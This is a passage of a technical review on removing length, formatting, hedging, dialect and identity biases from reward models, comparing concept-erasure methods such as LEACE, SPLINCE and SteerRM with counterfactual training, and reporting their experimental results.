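Suppose a probe is trained on states (f, q), where f is 1 for formatted responses and −1 for plain ones, and q is 1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. If every formatted response in the training data is correct and every plain one is wrong, the only points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A boundary based on f alone is at distance 1 from each point, while a diagonal boundary based on f + q is at distance 1.41. A classifier that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training examples, therefore uses the diagonal, which depends on correctness as well as formatting.

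Deleting that direction changes the second coordinate from q to (q − f)/2. A reward head that uses only the second coordinate ignored formatting before the deletion. It now penalises formatting as strongly as it rewards correctness, so a correct formatted response and a wrong plain one both score 0.

Nonlinear erasers that follow a probe, such as MANCE, carry the same risk, since a flexible probe can use task features in more ways. Avitan and colleagues limit the damage by monitoring accuracy on a control task, but they acknowledge that this protects only the information they measure.

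The problem also makes a successful probe harder to interpret. Most nurses in the biographies are women, so a probe that detected only professions would still predict gender better than chance. Part of what researchers count as leaked gender information is therefore information about professions, and an eraser has to remove it to bring the probe down to chance. A better test for a reward model would use counterfactual pairs of equal quality that differ only in style.

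### When recovery matters for a reward model

If the edit is at the final hidden state and the linear head stays frozen, nonlinear recovery matters little. The head computes a single weighted sum, so it can't use most of what a flexible probe could extract from thousands of coordinates. In the two-circle example, a head that reads x can't compute the distance from the origin. Its scores still vary more for formatted responses, so best-of-N selection would favour them, but a probe that receives only the score would detect this difference. For a frozen head, such a probe is more informative than one that receives the whole state.

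Recovering an erased concept matters much more when other layers follow the edit, as they do in SteerRM, because those layers are nonlinear too. A successful probe at the edited layer shows that later layers could recover the concept, but their weights are fixed, and they may not compute the combination needed to do so.

Retraining increases the risk further. If annotators favoured lists, training rewards any feature that helps predict their choices, including traces of formatting that survived the edit. A retrained linear head must still give both styles the same average score on the data used for the edit, but it can favour lists on some prompts and penalise them on others. A new head with a hidden layer, or retrained layers above an early edit, would not have this restriction and could recover the concept completely, as the probe with squares did.

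Nonlinear erasure methods are harder to use with a frozen head than linear ones. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original state, as Avitan and colleagues point out, so the head may not fit it. MANCE keeps the number of dimensions the same but has to look up the nearest unedited states for every new response, which would slow down scoring.

The conditional autoencoder could avoid this problem. A developer could encode each response, decode it with the label always set to "plain", and pass the result to the original head. Under the theorem's ideal conditions, and if no two kinds of content are interchangeable in their probabilities, the decoded state is exactly the one the plain version would have had. The score would then be counterfactually invariant to formatting, and the reward model would not need retraining. Simai and colleagues found that this kind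 of conversion made text generated by language models less toxic, but they did not test it on reward models.

None of these studies ran a nonlinear probe on a reward model after erasure, so none directly measured how much length or style information could be recovered from one. The closest evidence is Avitan and colleagues' safety result. They used models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on which developers often build reward models, and the probe's lead was still 11.5 points after an edit that removed more than the single direction Fein and colleagues delete. A nonlinear probe could therefore probably recover part of an erased style concept from a reward model's hidden states, even when the frozen head's scores no longer depend much on it.

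## Identity signals: evidence from fairness studies of classifiers and reward models

Identity is harder to remove from a reward model's scores than length, because it isn't tied to a single feature of the text. Length can be measured by counting words, but a reader can infer a person's gender or race from a name, a pronoun, a dialect or the topic, and often from several of these at once.

Suppose pronouns and first names both reveal the gender of the person a response describes, and the two always agree in the preference data. The annotators favoured men, so the reward model has learned to add 0.2 points for a male pronoun and 0.2 for a male name. A developer now trains it on counterfactual pairs in which only the pronouns change. The weight on pronouns falls to 0, but the weight on names can rise to 0.4 because names still predict the annotators' choices. Responses about men then still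 score 0.4 points higher than responses about women, but a test that swaps only pronouns shows no bias.

Erasing the average difference between the two groups of responses would remove both cues at once, along with anything else that differs between the groups, such as topic. In the worked example on length, edited pairs were the better way to define the concept. The choice is less clear for identity, because edited pairs miss any cue that nobody edited, while ordinary data include differences that should affect the reward.

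Some answers should depend on the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. By their labels, 1,737 pairs should get the same response, such as cooking instructions for a Black or a white user. Another 379 need different responses, such as lists of notable female or male filmmakers. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach is reasonable. A model that always ignored race and gender would therefore go wrong on about 15% of the pairs.

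### Erasing gender from biographies

Researchers usually test identity erasure on Bias in Bios, the biographies dataset from the probing studies. A classifier that associates surgeons with men will miss a larger share of female surgeons than of male ones. Researchers measure this as the gap between men and women in the true positive rate, the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it. If it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female ones, the gap is 0.20. The overall figure is the root mean square of the gaps across professions, which gives extra weight to large gaps.

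The original LEACE experiment measured this gap for a linear classifier that reads BERT's final hidden state:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, retrained classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

With the classifier unchanged, LEACE more than halved the gap but lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between the gap in each profession and its share of women fell from 0.87 to 0.39. Retraining the classifier on the edited states recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The edited states of female and male surgeons can still differ, and a retrained classifier can learn to use that difference. A developer who erases identity from a reward model therefore has a good reason to leave the reward head frozen.

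INLP also roughly halved the gap for BERT when Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it, but its many projections cost far more profession accuracy.

Holstege and colleagues made the test harder by varying how strongly gender and profession were correlated in the training data. They reduced the task to distinguishing professors from everyone else, edited the final states of a fine-tuned BERT and retrained the last layer with regularisation. Gender and profession were uncorrelated in the test data, so a classifier that relied on gender would do badly. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with the task label, outperformed LEACE by a wider margin, both in overall accuracy and for the worst-off combination of gender and profession. LEACE lost more because the signal for "professor" increasingly pointed in the same direction as the signal for gender.

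Another experiment by Holstege and colleagues is closer to a reward model with a frozen head, because they edited the last layer of several Llama models without retraining anything. The models continued sentences about people with various jobs, and the researchers measured the odds of "he" against "she". Each job title has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table gives the factor by which one extra point on each score multiplies the odds of "he", so a value of 1 means no influence. SAL is spectral attribute removal, which is related to difference-of-means projection.

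| Edit | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the influence of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. Their effects on factual influence differed much more. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE cut factual influence by 60% and SPLINCE by 29%. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised factual influence well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not keep the behaviour of a frozen layer unchanged. SPLINCE also needs a label for the information worth keeping, which is easy to supply for "waitress" but much harder for everything that makes a response good.

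### Gender can stay readable within each profession

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed with INLP that erasing a concept from a whole dataset can leave it readable among examples with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He and colleagues, November 2026) calls this conditional leakage and distinguishes it from imputation, which is guessing the concept from the task label alone. If the task label is a profession, for example, someone might guess that a nurse is a woman, and no edit can prevent this without also hiding the profession.

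Suppose half of a set of biographies belong to nurses and half to surgeons, and that women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons. An ideal score for "nurse" would be 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon. Women would then average 0.8 and men 0.2, a difference that linear guardedness forbids, as in the length example. If the edited score still separates the professions by one point within each gender, it has to place women 0.6 points below men in the same profession:

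| | Nurse | Surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Woman | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Both genders now average 0.2, and no linear predictor can guess gender from the score across the whole dataset. But anyone who knows a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score. A female nurse's lead over a male surgeon has also shrunk from 1 point to 0.4.

The general result follows from splitting a covariance into two parts. Let q be the share of examples in class 1. Within classes 1 and 0, let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between the hidden state and the concept, m₁ and m₀ the average hidden states, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of examples with the concept. Then

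Cov(h, z) = q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

The last term comes from the association between concept and task. Linear erasure makes the left side zero. If the concept is more common in one class (ρ₁ ≠ ρ₀) and the classes still have different averages (m₁ ≠ m₀), the last term is not zero, so c₁ and c₀ can't both be zero. An edit therefore can't satisfy both the overall condition and the condition within each class unless it destroys the linear signal for the task.

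SPLINCE also has this problem, because it preserves the task signal by design. So does perfect nonlinear erasure. If the edited state is independent of the concept but still contains information about a task label associated with it, anyone who knows the label can learn something about the concept from the state.

Ordinary checks missed the remaining signal when He and colleagues erased signs of a chest tube from chest X-ray data while trying to keep those of a collapsed lung. They measured leakage as the probability that a predictor ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. On new patients, a stronger predictor that saw only the edited states reached 0.804. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886, so that score could have reflected the diagnosis rather than leftover signs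 of the tube. But when they compared only patients with the same diagnosis, a predictor still reached 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit.

Most of this leakage is nonlinear. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a logistic regression reached only 0.606. On face photographs, nonlinear predictors given the task label scored 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE, while a logistic regression on one of the four image models scored 0.579. A frozen linear reward head is therefore exposed to only a small part of this leakage. He and colleagues also worked only with images, and the association had a weak effect for most of their pairs of facial attributes.

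In a reward model, the classes would be good and bad responses, and the better method depends on whether the annotators' labels are fair. Suppose annotators gave lower ratings to responses in one dialect. If those responses really were worse, erasing dialect overall would make the reward model favour that dialect among equally good responses, as the example favours male nurses. Erasing dialect separately among good and bad responses would avoid this. But if the responses were just as good and the annotators were prejudiced, erasing dialect separately within the annotators' classes would preserve the prejudice, because this method treats their labels as correct. In that case, equalising the overall averages would be better.

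### Training classifiers on swapped identity words

Counterfactual logit pairing, the pair penalty from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, is the best-known way to train a text classifier on identity swaps. It was motivated by a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight".

The paper compared the logit pairing penalty with adding the swapped copies to the training data, and with blindness, which replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. Blindness and logit pairing both reduced sensitivity to swaps without harming accuracy. But blindness has no effect on identity words that are missing from the list. Some swaps also change the correct label. For example, "gay" can be an insult in a sentence where "straight" would not be. Penalizing the classifier for scoring such a pair differently trains it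 to overlook the insult.

Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a different kind of edit, which is meant to change the label. They found that training on these edits can stop a model from learning useful features that the editors left unchanged. Suppose positive film reviews tend to contain both "wonderful" and "I'll watch it again", and an editor turns each positive review into a negative one by changing only the adjective. "I'll watch it again" then occurs equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it, although it is a good clue in new reviews. Joshi and He concluded that the edits need to be more diverse. They also found that augmentation can strengthen existing spurious correlations.

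This matters for methods such as Crome, which rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. Swaps that leave the label unchanged have a related weakness. As in the example of names and pronouns, training covers only the words that someone thought to swap, and the model may come to rely more on the others.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2022) was an early study that tested both families of methods side by side. It compared five techniques, including counterfactual data augmentation and two projection methods, INLP and SentenceDebias. The strongest was a fourth, Self-Debias, which uses the model's own knowledge of stereotypes to steer its output. All the techniques worked less consistently for race and religion than for gender. Scores on the bias tests often improved only as the models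 became worse at predicting text, so it was hard to tell whether they were less biased or just less capable.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small by current standards, none was a reward model, and LEACE did not yet exist. Later erasure experiments compare different erasers, and later reward-model experiments compare different training methods, so the evidence for choosing between erasure and counterfactual training for identity signals is indirect.

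### Identity bias in reward models

Reward models respond to dialect in two ways that call for different remedies. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) compared reward models on texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models often gave the African American Language version a lower score. They were also about four percentage points less accurate at matching human preferences on African American Language texts.

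Erasure could remove the difference in average scores, but it is unlikely to reduce the loss of accuracy. Subtracting a dialect direction changes the scores of two responses in the same dialect by similar amounts, so it rarely changes which one scores higher. Improving accuracy would probably require training on more preference data in that dialect. Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language, which would push a language model towards answering in a different dialect from the user's.

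Ashwin Kumar, Yuzi He and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that a reward model's preferences also shift when an explicit statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", precedes otherwise identical text. The bias appeared across different preference datasets and model architectures, and augmenting the training data reduced it.

Demir and colleagues measured how a current reward model's scores change when only the prompt changes. They used an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, built on Qwen3. For each pair of prompts that should get the same answer, they sampled 16 responses to each version and scored every response under both prompts. They kept only responses without gendered or racial words, so that the text was identical in both cases.

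| | Race: white minus Black prompt | Gender: male minus female prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scores higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average difference, responses written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

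The average difference of about 0.24 does little harm, because best-of-N selection compares responses to one prompt, and a bonus that applies to all of them cancels. The difference between the last two rows does not cancel. A response scores higher when paired with the prompt it was written for, even though the response names no group. For gender, moving from the female to the male prompt shifts the comparison by 0.291 points towards the response written for the male prompt. If the two responses were tied under the female prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the one written for the male prompt a 57% chance of winning under the male prompt.

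Linear erasure would probably remove the harmless constant bonus but leave the harmful preference for matching responses. The bonus corresponds to the average difference between male and female prompts, so deleting that direction removes it. The preference depends on the combination of prompt and response, so it can average out to zero across prompts and survive the edit. A pair penalty that compares the same response's score under both prompts would act on both the bonus and the preference. Demir and colleagues did not test either remedy on the reward model itself, so these are predictions.

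### The causal reward model's discrimination test

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether their independence penalty reduces discrimination. They took 35,567 examples that mention demographic groups from a public preference dataset and sorted the groups into 60 bins. They trained an ordinary reward model and two causal ones, one with the unconditional penalty and one with the conditional penalty, which treats chosen and rejected responses separately. They then used each reward model to train a language model.

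The test was DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about decisions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Each question is repeated for people of different ages, races and genders. Explicit questions state these attributes, and implicit ones suggest them, for example through a name. The coefficients below measure how much each attribute changes the language model's decisions, so 0 means no discrimination.

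| Reward model used in training | Explicit, average | Implicit, gender | Implicit, race | Implicit, age | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

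The overall average fell by about a third with the conditional penalty and by about half with the unconditional one. Much of that improvement was in age bias. For implicit gender and race alone, the average coefficient was 0.206 with the ordinary reward model, 0.223 with the conditional penalty and 0.142 with the unconditional one. The conditional penalty did slightly worse than no penalty on these two because implicit gender bias rose from 0.181 to 0.264. The overall average listed for the conditional version also appears slightly too low. Wang, Zhao and colleagues give 0.158 as the average of its three implicit coefficients, but the correct average is 0.168, which would raise the overall figure to 0.089.

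The rise has at least two possible explanations. The conditional penalty allows any link between identity and the annotators' choices, so if annotators preferred responses that mention one gender, the reward model could keep that preference. Alternatively, the penalty may have made explicit gender words less useful and shifted weight to names. Both explanations are consistent with the unconditional penalty's much better result, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The coefficients have no error ranges, so chance may also have contributed.

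The causal reward models had little effect on general quality, as judged by GPT-4 on 1,000 other prompts. On explicit questions, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model raised bias from 0.007 to 0.018, and Demir and colleagues also found an increase on a similar version of the test. The causal reward models halved the bias found with the ordinary reward model but did not bring it below its level before reinforcement learning.

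### Equalising rewards across pairs of prompts

Demir and colleagues leave the biased reward model as it is and change how a language model learns from it. They use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to one prompt and favours those that score above their average. GRPO never compares responses to different prompts, so it can't detect that a model gives better advice to one demographic group than to another. They add this comparison for pairs of prompts that should get the same answer.

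Let x and x′ be the two prompts, and let μ and μ′ be the average rewards of the model's responses to them. The simplest version adds a penalty of

½ (μ − μ′)²

This has an obvious problem. If the reward model gives every response 0.24 points more under the male prompt, the penalty treats identical behaviour as unequal. Their main method therefore scores both sets of responses under the same prompt. A set of fixed rules, written here as τ, swaps "she" with "he", "mother" with "father" and so on, so that a response to one prompt reads as if it addressed the other. If y is a response to x and y′ a response to x′, the penalty is

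½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

A bonus that depends only on the prompt now cancels within each bracket, so the remainder measures how much the reward model prefers the responses that the language model wrote for that group.

They also tried two alternatives. Response matching makes the model predict similar next words under both prompts. Reward symmetrisation gives each response the average of its scores under the two prompts. Averaging doesn't penalise inequality, since a response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats a response that scores 5 under both.

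Demir and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. The resulting model was even-handed but not very helpful. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each method. Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but also more biased. That model had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval and the lowest marks from a panel of three language-model judges. The judges checked for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for unrequested remarks about identity.

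The method that scores both sets under the same prompt got the highest marks from the judges, and its reward on prompts without demographic content stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO. It slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it. The judges' marks are also noisy, although averaging over many responses reduces the noise. Their chance-corrected agreement on prompts that should get the same answer was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

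Multiple-choice tests are not enough. The model trained with response matching did well on them, but its longer answers diverged depending on the person described. Asked about the role of a female change-management executive, the model recommended integrating a "gender perspective" into every initiative. For a male executive, it described the ordinary duties of the job. The two answers began with nearly the same words, so a penalty on each next word had little to correct at the start and did not prevent the later additions.

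The swapping rules limit what the main method can equalise. They correctly leave phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged, but they also miss names and other indirect cues, and they swap words in the response that refer to someone other than the user. The training data cover only Black and white users, and only women and men. Like other methods that use counterfactual pairs, this one can therefore be criticised for correcting only the cues on a list.

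The main advantage of counterfactual training for identity signals is that a developer can apply it selectively. A fixed edit to a reward model's activations affects every prompt, so a developer would need a separate classifier to decide when to apply it. Demir and colleagues instead trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the penalty only to the pairs that should get the same answer. Kimi K2.5 wrote the pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled them under a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. The researchers acknowledge that people can reasonably dispute some of the labels.

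On prompts where identity should matter, the judges' scores stayed close to the starting level with the penalty but fell under ordinary GRPO. The model trained with the penalty used demographic information in its longer answers about as much as the model trained without it. But on multiple-choice questions that call for treating two groups differently, it gave fewer correct answers than the model trained with ordinary GRPO, and its DiscrimEval gap grew just as large.

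## Experiments that edit trained reward models

Editing a trained reward model can remove most of a bias towards length or against hedging, and usually lowers accuracy by about a point. Edits have left most of the bias in place for formatting and have failed on sycophancy. The most successful edits use counterfactual pairs to find what to delete, so in practice concept erasure and counterfactual training overlap.

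### Deleting one direction from the final hidden state

Fein and colleagues edited five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

Their edit is difference-of-means projection. For each bias, they find the direction from matched pairs of answers to the same question and scale it to length 1. With p as this direction, the edit replaces h with

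h − α(p·h)p

where α is the strength. At α = 1, which they use in nearly all their experiments, the edit deletes the direction completely. For length, where the pairs are concise and verbose maths solutions, a language model wrote the verbose version under instructions to make the solution at least two to three times longer and keep the answer. For hedging, one side begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other states the same answer directly.

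The table shows how often a correct maths answer outscored an incorrect one, before and after the length edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI, 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

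The difference between the two columns measures the length bias. Before the edit, it ranged from 34 points in favour of verbose answers (DeBERTa) to 25 points against them (AllenAI). Afterwards, it was at most 6.4 points in any model. The same procedure corrected biases in opposite directions because projection removes whatever weight the reward head gives to length, positive or negative. The Skywork Llama model improved least, and its change was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's high score on verbose answers depended entirely on their length. The verbose test answers came from the same kind of rewriting as the answers used to define the length direction, so the edit may also have removed sensitivity to other patterns typical of the rewriting model.

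The hedging edit worked at least as well. In the original models, adding a hedge to a correct answer lowered its success rate against a wrong answer by 22.6 points on average. After the edit, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

The edited models still responded to hedging in a useful way. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the Skywork Llama model originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer almost every time, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After the edit, it preferred the direct version on 65% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 34% of those it had ranked wrongly. The edit removed the average effect of hedging but kept the variation between questions. A strict pair penalty would also have removed that variation, which was useful here.

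Complete deletion can make a reward model worse. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the model had the answer right. Deleting the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model. Deleting them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. A developer therefore needs some labelled data to set the strength for each model.

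Results for position bias were also uneven. On multiple-choice maths questions, DeBERTa's accuracy depended heavily on whether the correct answer was option A, B, C or D, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points across positions. Deleting the position directions reduced the standard deviation to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but left it almost unchanged for the Skywork Llama model, where it went from 7.6 to 7.7 points.

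### The cost in reward accuracy

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit. Deleting several bias directions at once gave the same average. The AllenAI model lost the most among the four stronger models, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. The smallest Skywork model lost 0.8 points, and the two larger ones changed by at most 0.1. DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, but it was already close to the score from random guessing, about 25%.

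Fein and colleagues describe the edited models as non-inferior to the originals, meaning a statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 percentage points or more. They chose this margin to match the spread among the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The margin is too generous, because an edit could turn the best reward model into the fifth best and still pass. The Skywork Llama model errs on 10.6% of the benchmark, so a loss of 5 points would increase its errors by nearly half.

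The measured losses are more informative than the test. Most are small enough that the models would probably pass if the margin were 2 points, but the AllenAI model probably would not, since its measured loss is 1.9.

### Length on other kinds of prompt

The length direction came only from maths problems, so RewardBench 2 also tests whether the edit works on other prompts. It worked in DeBERTa, where the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model and rose slightly in all three Skywork models.

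Fein and colleagues argue that the newer models had overcorrected by learning to penalise verbosity, and that the rise occurs because removing this penalty restores some of the reward for long answers. The maths results support this explanation, since the AllenAI model had penalised verbose answers the most.

Long answers on RewardBench 2 may deserve higher scores on average, but this explanation would be more convincing if the AllenAI model had also become more accurate on that benchmark after the edit. Its accuracy fell, so a direction found in maths solutions may also contain information that is useful for judging other text. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of data matters for open-ended prompts, and they built a new direction from such prompts for their best-of-N tests.

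The hedging edit transferred more clearly. It changed which response a model preferred in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of each response from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred responses averaged 3.3, compared with 2.4 for the previously preferred ones.

### How much of the bias lies along one direction

To check whether removing one direction was enough, Fein and colleagues ran one round of INLP on verbose and concise answers, then trained a second logistic regression on what remained after the removal. They report the probability that the classifier ranks a random verbose answer above a random concise one, where 0.5 is chance.

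After one deletion, this probability fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in the AllenAI model, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model. The other three models ended between 0.587 and 0.655. Fein and colleagues conclude that one direction usually captures most of the length signal, but that the signal spans several directions in the smallest Skywork model.

The result for the smallest model has another possible explanation, because one round of INLP often leaves a concept readable even when a difference-of-means projection would not. The check therefore tests a slightly different edit from the one Fein and colleagues apply to the rewards.

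All these probes were linear, so a neural network or kernel classifier might still recover length even where a linear probe scored 0.509.

### Agreement with the user

The edit did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added the user's opinion to each prompt, as in "I think the answer is 12", and found the direction that separates answers that agree with the user from answers that disagree. They then measured harmful agreement, where a model that had ranked the correct answer first switches to a wrong one because the user suggested it, and helpful agreement, where a model that had been wrong switches to the user's correct answer.

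| Model and questions | Harmful agreement | Helpful agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AllenAI, GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| AllenAI, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork Llama 8B, GSM8K | 51.0% → 46.9% | 50.2% → 29.0% |

Making the score ignore the user's opinion unavoidably loses some helpful agreement. A model that ignored the opinion completely would never change its ranking in response to it, so both rates would be zero. The Skywork Qwen model moved in that direction. Strict counterfactual training on prompts with and without the opinion would have the same effect. The trade-off therefore comes from treating agreement as spurious when it is sometimes good evidence.

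The AllenAI result on GSM8K is worse than this trade-off requires, because harmful agreement rose while helpful agreement fell sharply. The deleted direction must have contained information the model used to judge answers. Fein and colleagues also found that a logistic regression separated harmful from helpful agreement poorly, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models. There is therefore little linear signal that an edit could use to remove one and keep the other.

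### The writing style of particular models

The fifth bias that Fein and colleagues studied is a preference for text that sounds like a particular language model. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given response, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average size of the correlation was about 0.1, but the largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

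All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the three Skywork models disfavoured text typical of the much older Llama 2 models. It is unclear how much of this pattern is bias, because newer models may write better answers.

Fein and colleagues argue that no simple linear edit can fix this preference, because a logistic regression separated the styles only moderately well, with scores of 0.66 to 0.85. But after one deletion, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length. This suggests that a linear edit might remove more of the style signal than they expect, although it could also remove real quality.

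### Sparse autoencoder features

The edits so far delete a whole direction, which may combine a bias with useful information. A sparse autoencoder offers smaller units to delete. It consists of an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of features f, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from f. A common training loss is

|h − decoder(f)|² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable. One feature in Llama 3.1, for example, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

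Sun and colleagues built SteerRM with publicly available autoencoders, which turn each hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 34 to 50 are active. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and a plain version of each with the same wording. Sun and colleagues computed each feature's average difference in activation between the two versions and favoured features with a large, consistent difference. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets the ten best features by these criteria to zero, decodes the result and passes it to the next layer.

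Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1, SteerRM raised accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split and by 1.0 on the Normal split. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the style bias remained. This is partly because Hard comparisons often pair a concise correct answer with a longer wrong one, and these features target Markdown rather than length.

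The gain depends on the pairs used to identify the features. In the main Skywork model, Hard accuracy rose by 0.8 points with 50 pairs, 1.4 with 100, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. The decoder also rebuilds hidden states imperfectly, and rebuilding a single layer without removing any features changed the reward by about 0.7 to 1.1 points on average. The main results compare SteerRM with the unedited model, so they don't separate the effect of removing features from that of rebuilding the states.

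Sun and colleagues also tried the method on politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The test had 200 pairs, so the recovery is a net gain of ten correct comparisons. They did not report how the edit affected the original answers, so part of the improvement could be unrelated to politeness.

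### Why subtracting the average difference failed

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary because a simpler edit failed. At each target layer, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain responses, then subtracted that average from every response's hidden states. Average accuracy on RM-Bench fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% across the six models, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

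This edit subtracts the same vector from every response, including those with no formatting, so it is not a projection. At the final hidden state, this would shift every score by the same amount and change no comparison. In earlier layers, it pushes plain text into a region that ordinary text may never occupy, and it repeats the shift at each target layer. In the main Skywork model, Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, so the edited model strongly preferred plain answers.

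A projection removes only as much of the direction as each response contains. Fein and colleagues' projections lowered accuracy by about a point or less on average, although they applied them only at the final layer. The comparison therefore shows that subtracting a constant is a poor edit, but not that an edit must use sparse features.

### Fixing individual neurons

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edits neurons (single coordinates of a layer's activations). It measures five cues in each of 500 benchmark examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. It then finds the neurons that correlate most strongly with each cue and fixes those neurons at their median values. The examples are ordinary responses rather than counterfactual pairs, so a neuron that correlates with length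 may also correlate with quality.

The researchers tested two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and FsfairX, which is based on Llama 3 8B. After searching for the best settings, they fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX declined from 49.8% to 49.0%.

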